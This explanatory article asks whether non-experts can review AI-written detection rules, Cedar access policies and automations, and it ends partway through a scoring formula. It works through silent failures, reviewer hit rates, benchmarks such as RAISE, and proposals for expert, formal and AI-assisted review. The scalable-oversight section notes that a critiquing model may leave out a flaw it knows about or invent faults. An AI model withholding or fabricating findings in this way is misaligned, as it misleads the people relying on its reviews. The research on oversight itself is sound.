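# Can non-experts review AI-written detection rules, access policies and automations?

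## What detection rules, access policies and automations do, and what reviewing them means

Organisations protect their computer systems partly with written instructions that computers apply automatically. Detection rules search activity logs for signs of an attack, access policies determine who may open which file, and automations respond to suspicious events, for example by locking an account. The term security-critical logic covers all rules, policies and automated workflows in which a mistake can let an attacker in, hide an attack or expose data.

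Specialists used to write this logic. AI systems now produce it from a request in plain English, and the requester is often the only person who looks at the result before it goes live. That person may be a ward manager or a junior analyst who cannot read the language it is written in. Whether they can review the logic depends on what it does, how it can fail, and what they would need to know to notice a failure.

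### The logic itself

A detection rule is a query that runs over system logs and raises an alert when events match a described pattern. The system that collects the logs and runs the queries is a SIEM, short for security information and event management. Suppose a hospital wants to know when somebody is guessing passwords: "Alert us when one account has ten or more failed logins within a few minutes." In ES|QL, the query language of the SIEM maker Elastic, the rule could look like this:

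```
FROM logs-*
| WHERE event.category == "authentication" AND event.outcome == "failure"
| STATS failures = COUNT(*) BY user.name
| WHERE failures >= 10
```

Each line works on the output of the line before it. The first picks the logs, the second keeps only failed logins, the third counts them for each user name, and the fourth drops every user with fewer than ten. Any row that remains becomes an alert. Elastic's *ES|QL rules* gives a similar query, which runs every five minutes over the last six minutes of logs. The schedule affects what the rule detects, because someone who tries nine wrong passwords, waits ten minutes and tries nine more never triggers an alert.

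The third line sets how the rule groups its counts, which is a bigger choice. A rule that groups its counts applies its threshold to each group separately, as Elastic's *Threshold rules* explains. Counting per user catches a thousand password guesses against one account but misses password spraying, where an attacker tries one guess against each of a thousand accounts, because each account then has a count of one. Counting per source address would catch spraying from a single machine but miss guesses spread across many machines.

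An access policy is a formal statement of who may do what to which resource, under which conditions. The hospital's might be: "Nurses may read the records of patients on their own ward." In Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed, this becomes:

```
permit (
  principal is Nurse,
  action == Action::"readRecord",
  resource is PatientRecord
)
when { principal.ward == resource.ward };
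```

The principal is whoever makes the request. Cedar denies a request if no policy permits it, and a policy that begins with "forbid" overrides any that permit it. *Attribute Based Access Control ABAC*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives a nearly identical example, in which all nurse practitioners in cardiology may view the records of heart patients. The rule doesn't name individual nurses or patients, so a new nurse practitioner gains access once the personnel system records the right department, without anyone editing the policy. NIST considers this a main benefit of the approach. A mistake in the policy would also apply automatically to people the hospital hires later.

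An automation is a workflow or script that acts by itself when a trigger occurs. "When the failed-login alert arrives, disable the account and open a ticket" could become a few lines of Python (the directory and ticket functions here are invented):

```
def on_alert(alert):
    account = directory.find(alert.user_name)
    if account:
        directory.disable(account)
        tickets.create(f"Disabled {account.name} after alert {alert.id}")
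```

Any fault in an automation's trigger also affects the automation. This script and the failed-login rule each do exactly what was requested, but with both switched on, anyone who can reach the hospital's login page can lock a surgeon out by typing ten wrong passwords under the surgeon's name.

### From a request to a running rule

Elastic's *From plain English to production rule*, a product walkthrough, shows how people now obtain detection rules. In its example, an analyst wants to monitor Okta, a service that companies use to manage employee logins. The analyst asks for an alert when the same user, from the same source address, fails to log in three or more times because of bad credentials, fails at least one second-factor check, then logs in successfully, and then grants privileges or changes a policy. The AI assistant returns a complete query with a severity rating and a description.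 Elastic advertises the feature as "no query expertise required" and promises that "What you see in the editor will run."

The first draft was valid but differed from the request in two ways. It counted the four kinds of event for each pair of user and address and fired when all four counts were high enough, regardless of the order of the events. It also included every failed login, treating an expired password the same as a wrong one. An administrator who logged in, edited a policy and then failed a later login could set it off. Elastic's writers knew to ask the assistant to fix both points, and it did. Elastic advises against this rule type for ordered sequences of events and recommends another, but a person without query expertise would not think to look up that advice.

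The corrected rule still has another weakness. It requires all four stages to share one source address, a condition the assistant translated faithfully from the request. If an attacker guesses passwords from one group of machines and logs in from another, no pair of user and address meets every condition, so the rule doesn't detect the attack.

Similar tools exist for access policies and automations. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a tool that lets security, compliance and operations teams turn natural language into Cedar policies controlling what AI agents may do. *Introducing the next generation of SOC automation* (ShiranShuster, 2026) presents an automation generator for Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM. The suggested prompt is close to the hospital's: take the user from the alert, disable the account, open a ticket and tell the team. Microsoft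 writes that the generator "broadens the range of team members who can contribute to security automation". It also requires human review, and a new playbook (Sentinel's term for an automation) stays inactive until an authorised user enables it.

Reviewing is the step between generation and that switch, when somebody looks at the item and approves or rejects it. The step can be short. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026), which describes a system that fills in rule templates automatically, puts an analyst's review at a few minutes per rule, compared with 30 to 60 minutes for writing one by hand. According to *How It's Made* (2026), a study of how engineers create network detection rules, earlier research suggests that most rules receive updates only to their descriptive data, not to their detection logic. If that also holds for AI-written rules, the logic that passes review usually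 stays unchanged, which leaves few later chances to catch a mistake.

### Valid rules with the wrong meaning

Cedar rejects the nurse policy if the semicolon at the end is missing. This is a syntax error: the text breaks the grammar of the language, and software detects it immediately. A rule with a semantic error is valid and runs, but does something other than what its author intended.

Some mistakes are grammatically valid but can still be caught automatically. Cedar's documentation shows a policy with "Uzer" typed for "User". The grammar allows any name there, so the policy is well formed, but it never applies to anyone. To catch this, Cedar needs a schema, which lists the types, attributes and actions that exist in the application. A validator compares the policy with the schema and reports misspelt names, comparisons of text with numbers, and conditions that can never be true. Cedar's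 developers have proved mathematically that a validated policy will not cause most kinds of run-time error, provided that the requests also fit the schema.

None of this shows whether the policy is the right one. Changing "ward" to "hospital" on both sides of the nurse policy's last line would let every nurse read every record in the building. The validator would report no error if the schema lists a hospital for both nurses and records. Further checks can flag a policy that permits everything or nothing, which hardly anyone wants, but the altered policy does neither. A tool could detect the mistake only if it had been told that the hospital meant to restrict access by ward.

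Semantic errors can also mislead a person who reads the code. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a policy that allows bulk discounts on orders of 50 items or more, unless the order includes limited-edition products. An edit adds a second condition to that exception, limiting it to orders of more than 200 items. The edited policy is longer and looks stricter, but it now allows a discount on an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old version denied. Although adding a condition to a permission narrows it, adding one to an exception narrows the exception and so widens the permission.

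A detection rule can be syntactically valid but still weak. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026), a paper on an AI model for writing rules, lists causes such as the wrong log source, missing filters, and reliance on data that the organisation does not collect. In *AVDA* (2026), Bulut, DePaolis and colleagues at Microsoft found that AI-written rules nearly always had valid syntax but were seldom logically equivalent to the expert's version.

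### Failures that nobody notices

Suppose the hospital's login system records "failure" and the rule looks for "failed". The rule runs every five minutes, finds nothing and raises no alert. To the analyst, this looks the same as a week without attacks. A fault like this, which produces no error message and no visible symptom in normal use, is called a silent failure.

Which mistakes are silent depends on the kind of logic.

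| | Too broad | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rule | Alerts on normal activity, and analysts complain | Misses attacks, with no symptom |
| Access policy | Lets in people who should stay out, with no symptom | Blocks people from their work, and they complain |
| Automation | Acts on innocent accounts, and their owners complain | Does nothing during an attack, with no symptom |

*Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of how mistakes in access policies are discovered. When a system wrongly denies someone access, an administrator hears about it and changes the settings. When it wrongly grants access, the mistake often goes unnoticed until a permission review, a simulated attack or a real incident reveals it. In one case, the maintainer of a packaged copy of the website software Drupal had added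 database files and a rule to block public access to them. The rule blocked names ending in ".sql" but not the compressed form, ".sql.gz", so anyone could access a database dump containing user data and administrator accounts. Nobody had a reason to complain, and a quick test with an ordinary ".sql" file would have shown the rule working.

Detection rules can fail silently by missing the attacks they were written to catch. *You Cannot Escape Me* (2023) tested 292 rules in Sigma, a shared format that converts into the languages of different security monitoring systems (SIEMs). For each rule, the researchers looked for a reworded command that performs the same action without matching the rule. They could evade 110 rules completely and another 19 in part. Such a rule can pass every test that uses the standard form of the attack and still miss an attacker who adds a character that doesn't change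 what the command does.

One complication for a reviewer is that Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error during evaluation. If the policy was meant to permit something, people lose access and report it. If it was a "forbid" policy, the ban no longer applies, and anyone whom another policy permits gets access, with no complaints to reveal the error.

People also change the logic over time in response to complaints. Xiang and colleagues note that administrators often change access settings under pressure to unblock somebody's work, and the quickest fix is to widen a permission. When a detection rule raises too many alerts, the team tends to add exceptions or turn it off. Both fixes make the logic more likely to err in ways that nobody complains about, such as granting too much access or missing an attack. A long period without complaints is therefore weak evidence that a rule is right,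 and the review before activation has to find the faults that later use won't reveal.

### What a reviewer needs to know

"Expertise" runs together at least three kinds of knowledge, and people often have one without the others.

A reviewer who knows the rule language can tell that "BY user.name" produces a separate count for each user, or what happens to a permission when its exception shrinks. This is the knowledge that AI tools most clearly replace. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe *RulePilot*, an AI system that writes rules for the SIEM Splunk. They say that the human role shifts to validation, which doesn't require mastering rule grammar, but they still expect the junior operator who validates the rules to be familiar with the SIEM environment.

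That environment is the second kind, and it includes field names, roles and what normal activity looks like in this organisation. Examples are whether the log uses the word "failure" or "denied", and whether a backup program retries an old password two hundred times every night. Bulut and colleagues call such facts "tribal knowledge" and give the example of a server that scans the network for legitimate reasons. No schema records that the server is harmless, so an AI with full access to the schema still cannot tell that the rule should exclude it. Elastic gives a similar warning beneath its walkthrough and advises users to preview a rule on their own data. A preview helps more with false alarms than with missed attacks, since an empty result may mean either that no attack took place or that the rule cannot detect one. Elastic's writers had to add sample logs to make their rule produce an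 alert.

Reviewers also need to know how attackers work. Someone who reads ES|QL fluently and knows every server in the hospital, but has never heard of password spraying, would readily approve the failed-login rule. The code does what it was written to do, and recognizing that the rule is inadequate requires knowing how people break into accounts.

A non-expert here is someone who lacks at least one of these but may know more than an expert about other things. The ward manager knows that some nurses cover two wards at night, and that when a patient moves from surgery to intensive care, nurses on the new ward need to see the record within minutes. If the record's "ward" field holds the ward of admission, the policy above denies access to the nurses who now care for the patient and allows it to those who no longer do. A security engineer could read the code carefully and still miss this fault,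 because the code is consistent and the problem lies in how the hospital works. In NIST's description, too, the owner or administrator of a record creates the rule for it.

AWS claims that auditors without a technical background can understand a Cedar policy. This is plausible for its discount example, and the sales department is the right judge of whether the minimum order should be 50. But AWS also says in the same article that detecting contradictory and always-true conditions "isn't easy for humans". A reviewer has to find the case in which a policy goes wrong, which is a separate skill from understanding its gist.

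### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

Two numbers are enough to start comparing how well people review. The hit rate, h, is the share of faulty items that a reviewer rejects. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects. Both are needed because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate but lets no work through.

What an organisation cares about is the logic that ends up running. Let p be the share of items that are faulty before review. Of all items, p(1 − h) are faulty and get approved anyway, while (1 − p)(1 − f) are sound and get approved. So the share of approved items that are faulty is:

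**p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]**

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 AI-written rules with p = 0.3, h = 0.4 and f = 0.1, the reviewer rejects 120 of the 300 faulty rules and approves 180. The reviewer also rejects 70 of the 700 sound rules and approves 630. Of the 810 approved rules, 180 are faulty, or about 22%, compared with 30% before review.

A reviewer who approves everything has h = 0 and f = 0, so the formula returns p and the share of faulty items stays at 30%. The same happens whenever h equals f. Someone who rejects half of all items by tossing a coin also leaves the share at 30%, and throws away 350 sound rules. Review lowers the share only to the extent that the reviewer rejects faulty items at a higher rate than sound ones. Automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated aid when it is wrong, moves a reviewer towards approving everything, which leaves the share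 of faulty items unchanged even though someone has signed them off.

In the example, the share of approved rules that are faulty depends more on how many faults the reviewer catches than on how many sound rules they reject. If the reviewer stopped rejecting sound rules, the faulty share would fall only from 22% to about 20%. False alarms mainly waste work. To bring the faulty share down to 5% with f still at 0.1, the reviewer would have to catch about 89% of the faults. Better AI would also help. If p were 0.1 and the reviewer were unchanged, about 7% of approved rules would be faulty.

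Even a modest share of faulty rules adds up when rules work together. In Cedar, one mistaken permission is enough to allow access to a record, however many others are correct, unless a "forbid" policy blocks the request. If each approved policy independently has a 22% chance of being faulty, a set of ten has about a 92% chance of containing at least one faulty policy. Without review, that chance would be 97%.

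A single hit rate also doesn't show which faults get through. Suppose half of the 300 faulty rules would fail visibly and half silently, and the reviewer catches 70% of the visible faults but only 10% of the silent ones. The overall hit rate is still 0.4, and 180 faulty rules still pass. Of those, 45 would soon draw complaints and repairs. The other 135 would stay in place and look the same as working rules to the people who rely on them.

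## Four views of who should check AI-written security logic

Vendors, security engineers and researchers disagree about who should review AI-written security logic, though few of them hold any one view in pure form. Companies that sell rule-writing tools mostly say that the person who asked for a rule can also review it. Many security engineers and government agencies want approval from someone with security expertise. Researchers in formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove what software will do, think reading the logic is the wrong way to check it, no matter who reads it. Some AI safety researchers want other AI systems to look for faults and explain them to a human judge.

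### The person who asked for the rule

A company with two IT staff and hundreds of computers probably has no detection engineer to consult. Huntress' *AI SIEM Search*, a post by a SIEM vendor, describes a tool for such companies. Staff can type "show me failed logins on Eddie's machine", and the tool turns the request into a query and returns the matching logs. They can click a button to see the query, compare it with what they asked for, and learn the query language as they go. With two more clicks, they can save a useful search and schedule it as an hourly, daily or weekly alert. If these companies don't use rules that only a non-expert has reviewed, they may realistically have no rules.

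Requesters also know what they meant, which nobody else can tell from the code. And judging a finished rule looks easier than writing one. Elastic points out that an analyst writing the Okta rule by hand would need to know Okta's event names, the field that records why a login failed, and the functions that count each stage of the attack. Once the assistant has generated the rule, the analyst can ask it to explain the query or suggest a different threshold. In Elastic's account, the analyst still makes the decisions that matter: which events make up the attack, which thresholds suit the organisation, and whether the preview looks right.

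Vendors also offer AI help with writing security logic to non-specialists. Elastic's *Supercharge Your SOC* promises help with building rules to "anyone involved in security operations". AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* addresses "builders with varying degree of expertise" and adds automatic checks on the generated policies before enforcement.

Wang and colleagues describe the division of labour most explicitly. Senior analysts write good rules quickly but are expensive, while junior analysts take a long time and may write poor ones. The researchers designed RulePilot to imitate the senior analyst. It breaks a request into steps, such as choosing the log source, filtering events and counting them, then writes the rule from that plan and checks its draft for logic, syntax and efficiency. The junior analyst only has to validate the result. The researchers' user study included people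 with no SIEM background.

None of these companies or researchers proposes to do without expertise. Elastic says its assistant doesn't replace knowledge of detection, and the user it describes is an engineer who understands the attack. Wang and colleagues say human verification is essential before deployment because language models have trouble matching fields and handling conditions. This fits poorly with their division of labour, because someone who never learned the grammar has the least practice in checking details such as whether a rule looks for "failure" or "denied", or joins two conditions with the wrong operator.

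### Somebody with security expertise

A requester can compare a rule with the request, but sometimes the request itself is wrong, as it was when the analyst tied the Okta rule to a single source address. The argument for expert approval starts from this problem, because whether a rule is correct depends on how systems and attackers behave as well as on what the requester intended.

In SecurityWeek's *Silent Drift*, Vatsal Gupta, a senior security engineer at Apple who also researches the subject independently, lists faults that recur in AI-written access policies. The AI may leave out a restriction by region, department or owner, so that the policy applies everywhere, or make access permanent when it should depend on a time window or an approval. It may also invent an attribute that the system lacks, or write a rule about the wrong action.

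In another of Gupta's patterns, the policy includes the exception but omits the ban. Suppose the hospital wants only the psychiatric team to read psychiatric notes, and the AI writes a Cedar policy permitting the team to read them. That is enough if no other policy grants access, since Cedar denies whatever no policy permits. But if an older policy lets every doctor read every note, they can all still read the psychiatric ones. Restricting access to the psychiatric team then requires a "forbid" policy as well. A reviewer has to know how Cedar combines policies and which others are in force to notice that the "forbid" policy is missing.

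Oracle's A-Team blog gives an example of a request with a similar difficulty. The DevOps team should be able to read everything in the company's cloud account, change resources in two areas of it, and have no access to the human resources area. The first and last requirements conflict, so a reviewer can't tell what the generated mix of "allow" and "deny" statements does without knowing how Oracle's system resolves such conflicts. The blog says language models "help you write faster" but "do not replace security review", and it recommends manual review, tests outside the live system, and a check of the audit logs.

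Government agencies take a similar view of AI-written software in general. The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, write in *AI Coding Assistants* (2024) that such tools "are no substitute for experienced developers". According to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*, the June 2026 edition of Australia's Information Security Manual appears to treat AI as a way to help qualified staff do more, not as a replacement for them. According to iTnews' *ASD draws a hard line on developers lacking security skills*, Australian government agencies, and organisations that process government data, must follow the manual.

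The bluntest statements are about vibe coding, which means building software by prompting an AI and accepting its code with little or no reading. An article in Lawfare argues that people who never deal with the code cannot assess its quality. Woollven, one of the people interviewed for ITPro's *Vibe coding security risks and how to mitigate them*, would let nothing ship "without sign-off from someone who knows what they're looking at". These warnings apply only partly to security rules, because a four-line detection rule is far easier to read than an application. Still, the hospital's failed-login rule shows that four lines can hide a serious gap.

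For automations, experts might be involved earlier. CyberScoop reports that guidance from the US NSA and partner agencies on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, recommends that a human approve high-impact actions and that the system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions those are. An organisation could follow this by having experts draw up the list once, while less expert staff approve individual actions.

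Supporters of expert review think that rules and policies also need testing. Gupta warns that organisations may end up with thousands of subtly flawed policies, because AI lets them generate and deploy policies continuously. No security team could read that many carefully, and Gupta asks for tests and automatic validation between generation and enforcement. infosecb's *Detection Authoring*, a practitioner's guide to how far teams have adopted AI for writing rules, keeps human approval even at its most advanced level, where AI agents draft and test the rules. But it recommends "Tests, not eyeballs" for catching a rule that uses AND where it should use OR.

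### A machine that compares the rule with stated intent

If experts also miss such faults by eye, a check that doesn't depend on reading makes sense. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues for such checks in general, using a small example. Someone asks an AI to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, which could mean keeping one copy of each number, giving 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that appears more than once, giving 1, 3, 4. The AI typically writes code for the first interpretation. A user who meant the second could study that code line by line and find no errors, because it correctly implements the first.

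Lahiri, who works at Microsoft Research, thinks AI makes this old problem worse in two ways. AI systems produce code faster than people can examine it, and because the code looks right, its errors are harder to spot than those in hand-written code. Lahiri proposes using a specification, a precise statement of intended behaviour that software can check the code against. A specification can be as small as one test, such as the expected output for that list. It can also be a condition that the computer checks every time the program runs, or a logical statement that a verifier proves for every possible input. The fullest kind is a complete description in a specialised language, from which software generates the code. Lahiri advises starting with small tests where a request is ambiguous and putting effort into proofs where reliability matters more.

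Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, explain why access policies need a specification more than most software does. A program that writes outside its own memory often crashes, and a testing tool can recognise the fault without knowing what the program is for. But nothing crashes when one user can read another user's record. That is a fault only if somebody intended to prevent it, and the code doesn't record that intention. The researchers therefore have a reviewer approve small statements of intent before an AI writes the policy, and a verifier then checks the policy against those statements. They add that reading rules one at a time isn't enough, because rules that each look reasonable may together permit something nobody wanted.

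Proof can also catch problems that testing misses. Most development teams test sample cases, such as whether Alice can view a certain document. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, these tests catch only obvious problems, while its toolkit checks every request a policy could receive. This is possible because Cedar's designers left out loops and other features that make general programming languages hard to analyse. AWS also doubts that people can be the main safeguard when AI agents act, warning that having a person approve one action after another can lead to "approval fatigue".

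All of this moves the problem to the specification. Lahiri concedes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", and one of the paper's examples shows that specifications can mislead experts too. In the example, a program should return the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because it didn't require the result to include the common elements. Similarly, a security policy that denies everyone satisfies a specification that only restricts access.

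Vatsa and colleagues also acknowledge that the verifier will enforce a wrong statement if the reviewer approves it. In their running example, a musician wants band members to be able to download the tracks of a new album. If the system records "band member" as a general role, a member of any band can download them. Every later check uses the same definition and can't detect the mistake, so the reviewer has to catch it at the start.

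This leaves a good deal of work for the requester, and possibly for the expert. The ward manager can say that a nurse should not open records from another ward, but someone has to know that password spraying exists to include it in a specification for the failed-login rule. Automations are even harder to specify. The hospital's account-locking script waits for events and reacts to them, and Lahiri lists the form of a specification for such code as an open problem.

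### Another AI system, with a person as judge

The remaining proposal comes from research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI work that the supervisor could not do or fully judge unaided. Jan Leike, David Krueger and colleagues set out one version in 2018 in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They assume that evaluating an outcome is often easier than producing it. Where evaluation is too hard for a person, they suggest training AI assistants to help with separate parts of it. For the failed-login rule, one assistant might explain how the query counts events while another looks for attacks the rule would miss.

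Understanding a fault that someone else has pointed out is often much easier than finding it. Suppose an analyst has never heard of password spraying. An AI reviewer gives the analyst a sample log in which an attacker tries one password against each of a thousand accounts, and shows that the detection rule raises no alert. The analyst can confirm this by running the rule on the log. The AI has supplied the knowledge of attackers that the analyst lacked, so the analyst only has to judge one concrete case.

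Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei developed this idea more formally in 2018, in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and each earns a reward for winning. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If one AI calls the rule sound, the other can produce the sample log, and the first then loses unless it can show what is wrong with the log. The judge has to examine only the point on which the debaters still disagree at the end.

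They support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. A judge with limited computing time can check a single answer and its supporting evidence for any problem in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most researchers believe is much larger. So, in theory, a weak judge can supervise much stronger systems, though real debaters are imperfect and real judges have biases.

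Irving, Christiano and Amodei acknowledge this and leave open whether people judge well enough for the method to work. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI raised a different concern in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, that a model may have relevant knowledge about a flaw but leave it out of its critique. An AI reviewer can also report faults that don't exist, and a non-expert may find these hard to dismiss. The reviewer has no access to facts that nobody wrote down, such as which server is allowed to scan the network, so it depends on someone who knows the organisation to supply them.

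Interest in AI review extends beyond safety research. Computer Weekly reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants security leaders to consider how AI could review code written by people and by other AI systems. Vatsa and colleagues let a language model replace the human reviewer in approving statements of intent. RulePilot reviews its own drafts, though its designers still want a person to verify the result.

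### The questions that divide them

Few people on any side would deny that requesters know their own intent best, or that attackers exploit what requesters don't know. The sides disagree mostly about facts, which evidence could in principle settle.

1. How often is the logic wrong when it reaches the reviewer? If only one rule in a hundred were faulty, experts would spend most of their time confirming sound work. If the figure is closer to one in three, somebody or something has to catch most of the faults.

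2. Do non-experts see the faults, and reject faulty rules clearly more often than sound ones? The argument for experts needs a further fact, which is that experts do much better on the same rules.

3. Can an organisation induce reviewers to take more care? Warnings, explanations and a required sign-off cost little, and they should help if people miss faults through haste or too much trust in the AI. They would do much less for an analyst who lacks the relevant knowledge.

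4. Can a tool make the check easier? The ward manager may be unable to read Cedar but can answer whether a nurse in surgery should see the record of a patient in intensive care. The case for specifications depends on whether a manageable number of such questions can cover the situations in which a policy goes wrong, and on whether people answer them correctly.

5. Do AI reviewers add independent information? Suppose a person catches 40% of faults and an AI reviewer catches 60%. If their misses are unrelated, 24% of faults get past both of them. If the AI catches only faults that include all of those the person would have caught, 40% get past both and the person adds nothing. A reviewer built on the same model as the rule's author could do worse still, because it may share the misunderstanding that caused the fault.

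6. How much damage does a missed fault do? An automation that can disable any account needs a better review than one that can only suggest doing so. The hospital might let the ward manager approve changes that only narrow access, since nurses who lose access will complain, and send changes that widen it to a security engineer. Such a division would work only if the platform could tell the two kinds of change apart reliably.

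## How often AI-written rules and policies are wrong while looking right

AI models write access policies that a validator nearly always accepts, but many of these policies allow or deny the wrong requests. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, asked two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, to turn 375 plain-English access requirements into Cedar policies. GPT-6 Astra wrote 367 valid policies (97.9%), but only 126 (33.6% of the 375) were correct. All 375 of Opus 5's policies were valid, and 115 (30.7%) were correct.

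To count as correct, a policy had to pass every check in a verification plan for that requirement. Some checks set a limit on access and fail if the policy permits any request beyond it. Others require the policy to permit certain requests, so a policy can't pass by denying everyone. Software runs each check against every request the schema allows. The plans average between seven and eight checks, and both models passed just over 70% of the checks in the average scenario, so many of the failed policies were mostly right, though such a policy can still let the wrong person in.

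### A payment policy that fails at night

One requirement concerns payments. Finance managers may issue them during business hours and at no other time. The invoice must also be approved, except when the manager is using the corporate network. The exception removes the need for approval but not the limit on hours. A natural way to write this in Cedar is one rule for the normal case and another for the exception (with simplified names):

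```
permit (principal is Employee, action == Action::"pay", resource is Invoice)
when { principal.financeManager && context.businessHours && resource.approved };

permit (principal is Employee, action == Action::"pay", resource is Invoice)
when { principal.financeManager && context.corporateNetwork };
```

The symbol "&&" means "and". Suppose a finance manager in the office at 11 p.m. tries to pay an invoice that nobody has approved. The first rule doesn't apply, because it requires business hours. The second rule checks only the manager's role and the network. Both meet its conditions, so the rule permits the payment, although the requirement bans all payments at that hour.

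A correct version puts everything in one rule, where "||" means "or":

```
permit (principal is Employee, action == Action::"pay", resource is Invoice)
when {
  principal.financeManager && context.businessHours
  && (context.corporateNetwork || resource.approved)
};
```

Now the business-hours condition is false at 11 p.m., so the rule doesn't apply and Cedar denies the payment. Keeping the two original rules and adding a third that forbids every payment outside business hours would work equally well.

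A finance manager's request can come by day or at night, from the corporate network or from home, and for an approved or an unapproved invoice. The faulty policy decides six of these eight combinations correctly. A reviewer could try an unapproved invoice from the office by day, the same invoice from home, and an approved invoice from home at night, and get the right answer each time. The policy fails only at night on the corporate network, and a manager whose payment goes through then has no reason to report it.

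Zhou and colleagues wrote this faulty policy themselves as an illustration, but the models' real errors also allowed too much access more often than too little. GPT-6 Astra failed 36% of the checks that limit access and 20% of those that require it. Opus 5 failed 40% and 12%, respectively.

### Why other tests find fewer errors

Vatsa and colleagues, some of whom also worked on RAISE, found a much lower error rate. As a baseline for AutoCedar, their system for checking policies against approved statements of intent, they had OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna write policies directly from 200 requirements. Of the resulting policies, 132 (66%) permitted exactly the same requests as a reference policy.

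The difference doesn't come from a more lenient criterion. A verification plan can let a policy either allow or deny some requests, whereas a policy that has to match a reference exactly has no such freedom. The two studies used different models, but the choice of requirements probably matters more. GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, was given both kinds of test. At its low-effort setting, it met the plan in a single attempt on 85 of 100 tasks from CedarBench, a benchmark by Vatsa and colleagues. At a higher setting, it succeeded on 38% of RAISE's 375 scenarios. About a third of CedarBench's tasks modify Cedar's official examples, such as by adding a role, while RAISE's requirements combine restrictions with exceptions and overrides.

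The figures also depend on the grading method. A conventional program produced the reference policies for the 200 cases by translating structured specifications. An AI pipeline running on GPT-5.5 derived the RAISE checks from the English text. GPT-5.5 outscored both newer models on those checks, perhaps because the checks reflect how GPT-5.5 interpreted ambiguous requirements. Zhou and colleagues exclude GPT-5.5 from their comparison because it was used to build the test.

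Some of RAISE's checks are probably wrong, since the researchers reviewed only a sample of them against the requirements. When Vatsa and colleagues generated plans for their own 200 cases, 19 of the 197 completed plans ruled out the reference policy. If a tenth of RAISE's plans had the same defect, and every policy those plans rejected was right, GPT-6 Astra's success rate would rise to about 44%, and most of its policies would still be wrong.

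The researchers invented the organisations and rules behind both sets of requirements, and an AI model turned them into English. Vatsa and colleagues say their text is more explicit than real requirements documents, so real requests could well produce more errors. They also tested GPT-6-Luna on existing requirements documents for three software systems, where it had to design the schema as well as write the policy. The resulting policies gave the correct decision on 42 of 47 access requests for a course registration system and 16 of 17 for a conference system, but only 51 of 189 for a healthcare system called iTrust.

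These counts leave out requests that the model's schema could not express, including more than half of those for the conference system. The healthcare schema could express most requests, but only because it used generic resources and broad actions, which lost distinctions the policy needed. The hospital's nurse policy depends on such a distinction, because it has to separate the patients on a nurse's ward from everyone else in the building.

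Gupta, the Apple engineer who listed recurring faults in AI-written policies, has also measured some of them. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) asked a Claude model to translate 372 statements into Rego, another policy language. Only 15% of the statements led to a fully correct policy, mostly because the model often returned no policy at all, which a requester would notice. Of the 77 policies it did write, 57 (74%) passed every test, and at least six of the other 20 failed only a style check.

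An automatic generator wrote the tests, and passing them doesn't prove that a policy matches the request, so 74% may be too high. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy list faults that pass both compilation and style checks, including a policy for "the assigned nurse" that admits every nurse and one that omits the restriction "for their team". Three of the five policies about people's own records didn't check ownership, and four of the nine that were meant to depend on a record's status, such as "pending", didn't check status. The samples are tiny, but each of these omissions makes a policy too broad.

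### Detection rules that miss attacks

Researchers can test a detection rule on data in which they already know what is malicious. Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* with ADÉ, the rule-writing agent of the email security company Sublime Security. For each test, they withheld one rule written by Sublime's experts and gave the agent a malicious email that the rule would have caught. The agent analysed the email, wrote a rule, checked its syntax, ran it on past emails and revised it. The researchers then compared the agent's rule with the experts' rule on about 45,000 emails from a 14-day period, using labels from human experts.

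In the reported results for 11 pairs of rules, the human-written rules made 3,345 correct detections and raised 66 false alarms, while the AI-written rules made 740 correct detections and raised 16 false alarms. Ten of the 11 AI-written rules caught fewer malicious emails than their human-written counterparts, and ten raised no false alarms. The gap in detections varied widely, as four of the pairs show.

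| Type of email | Human rule: caught | Human rule: false alarms | AI rule: caught | AI rule: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business fraud with a mismatched reply address | 1,557 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Fake voicemail notice | 304 | 40 | 6 | 0 |
| Fake photo share | 231 | 9 | 202 | 0 |
| Impersonation of Coinbase | 33 | 2 | 116 | 16 |

The comparison favors the experts, who had studied many examples of each attack, while the agent started from one. Bertiger and colleagues acknowledge this and expected the agent to write narrow rules. But an office manager who forwards one suspicious email and asks for a rule to catch others like it also gives the AI only one example.

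The researchers' own scoring shows why a narrow rule can look good. Nobody knows how many attacks a mail system has missed, so they scored each rule only on the emails it flagged:

**score = ½ × (malicious emails flagged / all emails flagged + malicious emails that no other rule flagged / all emails flagged)**

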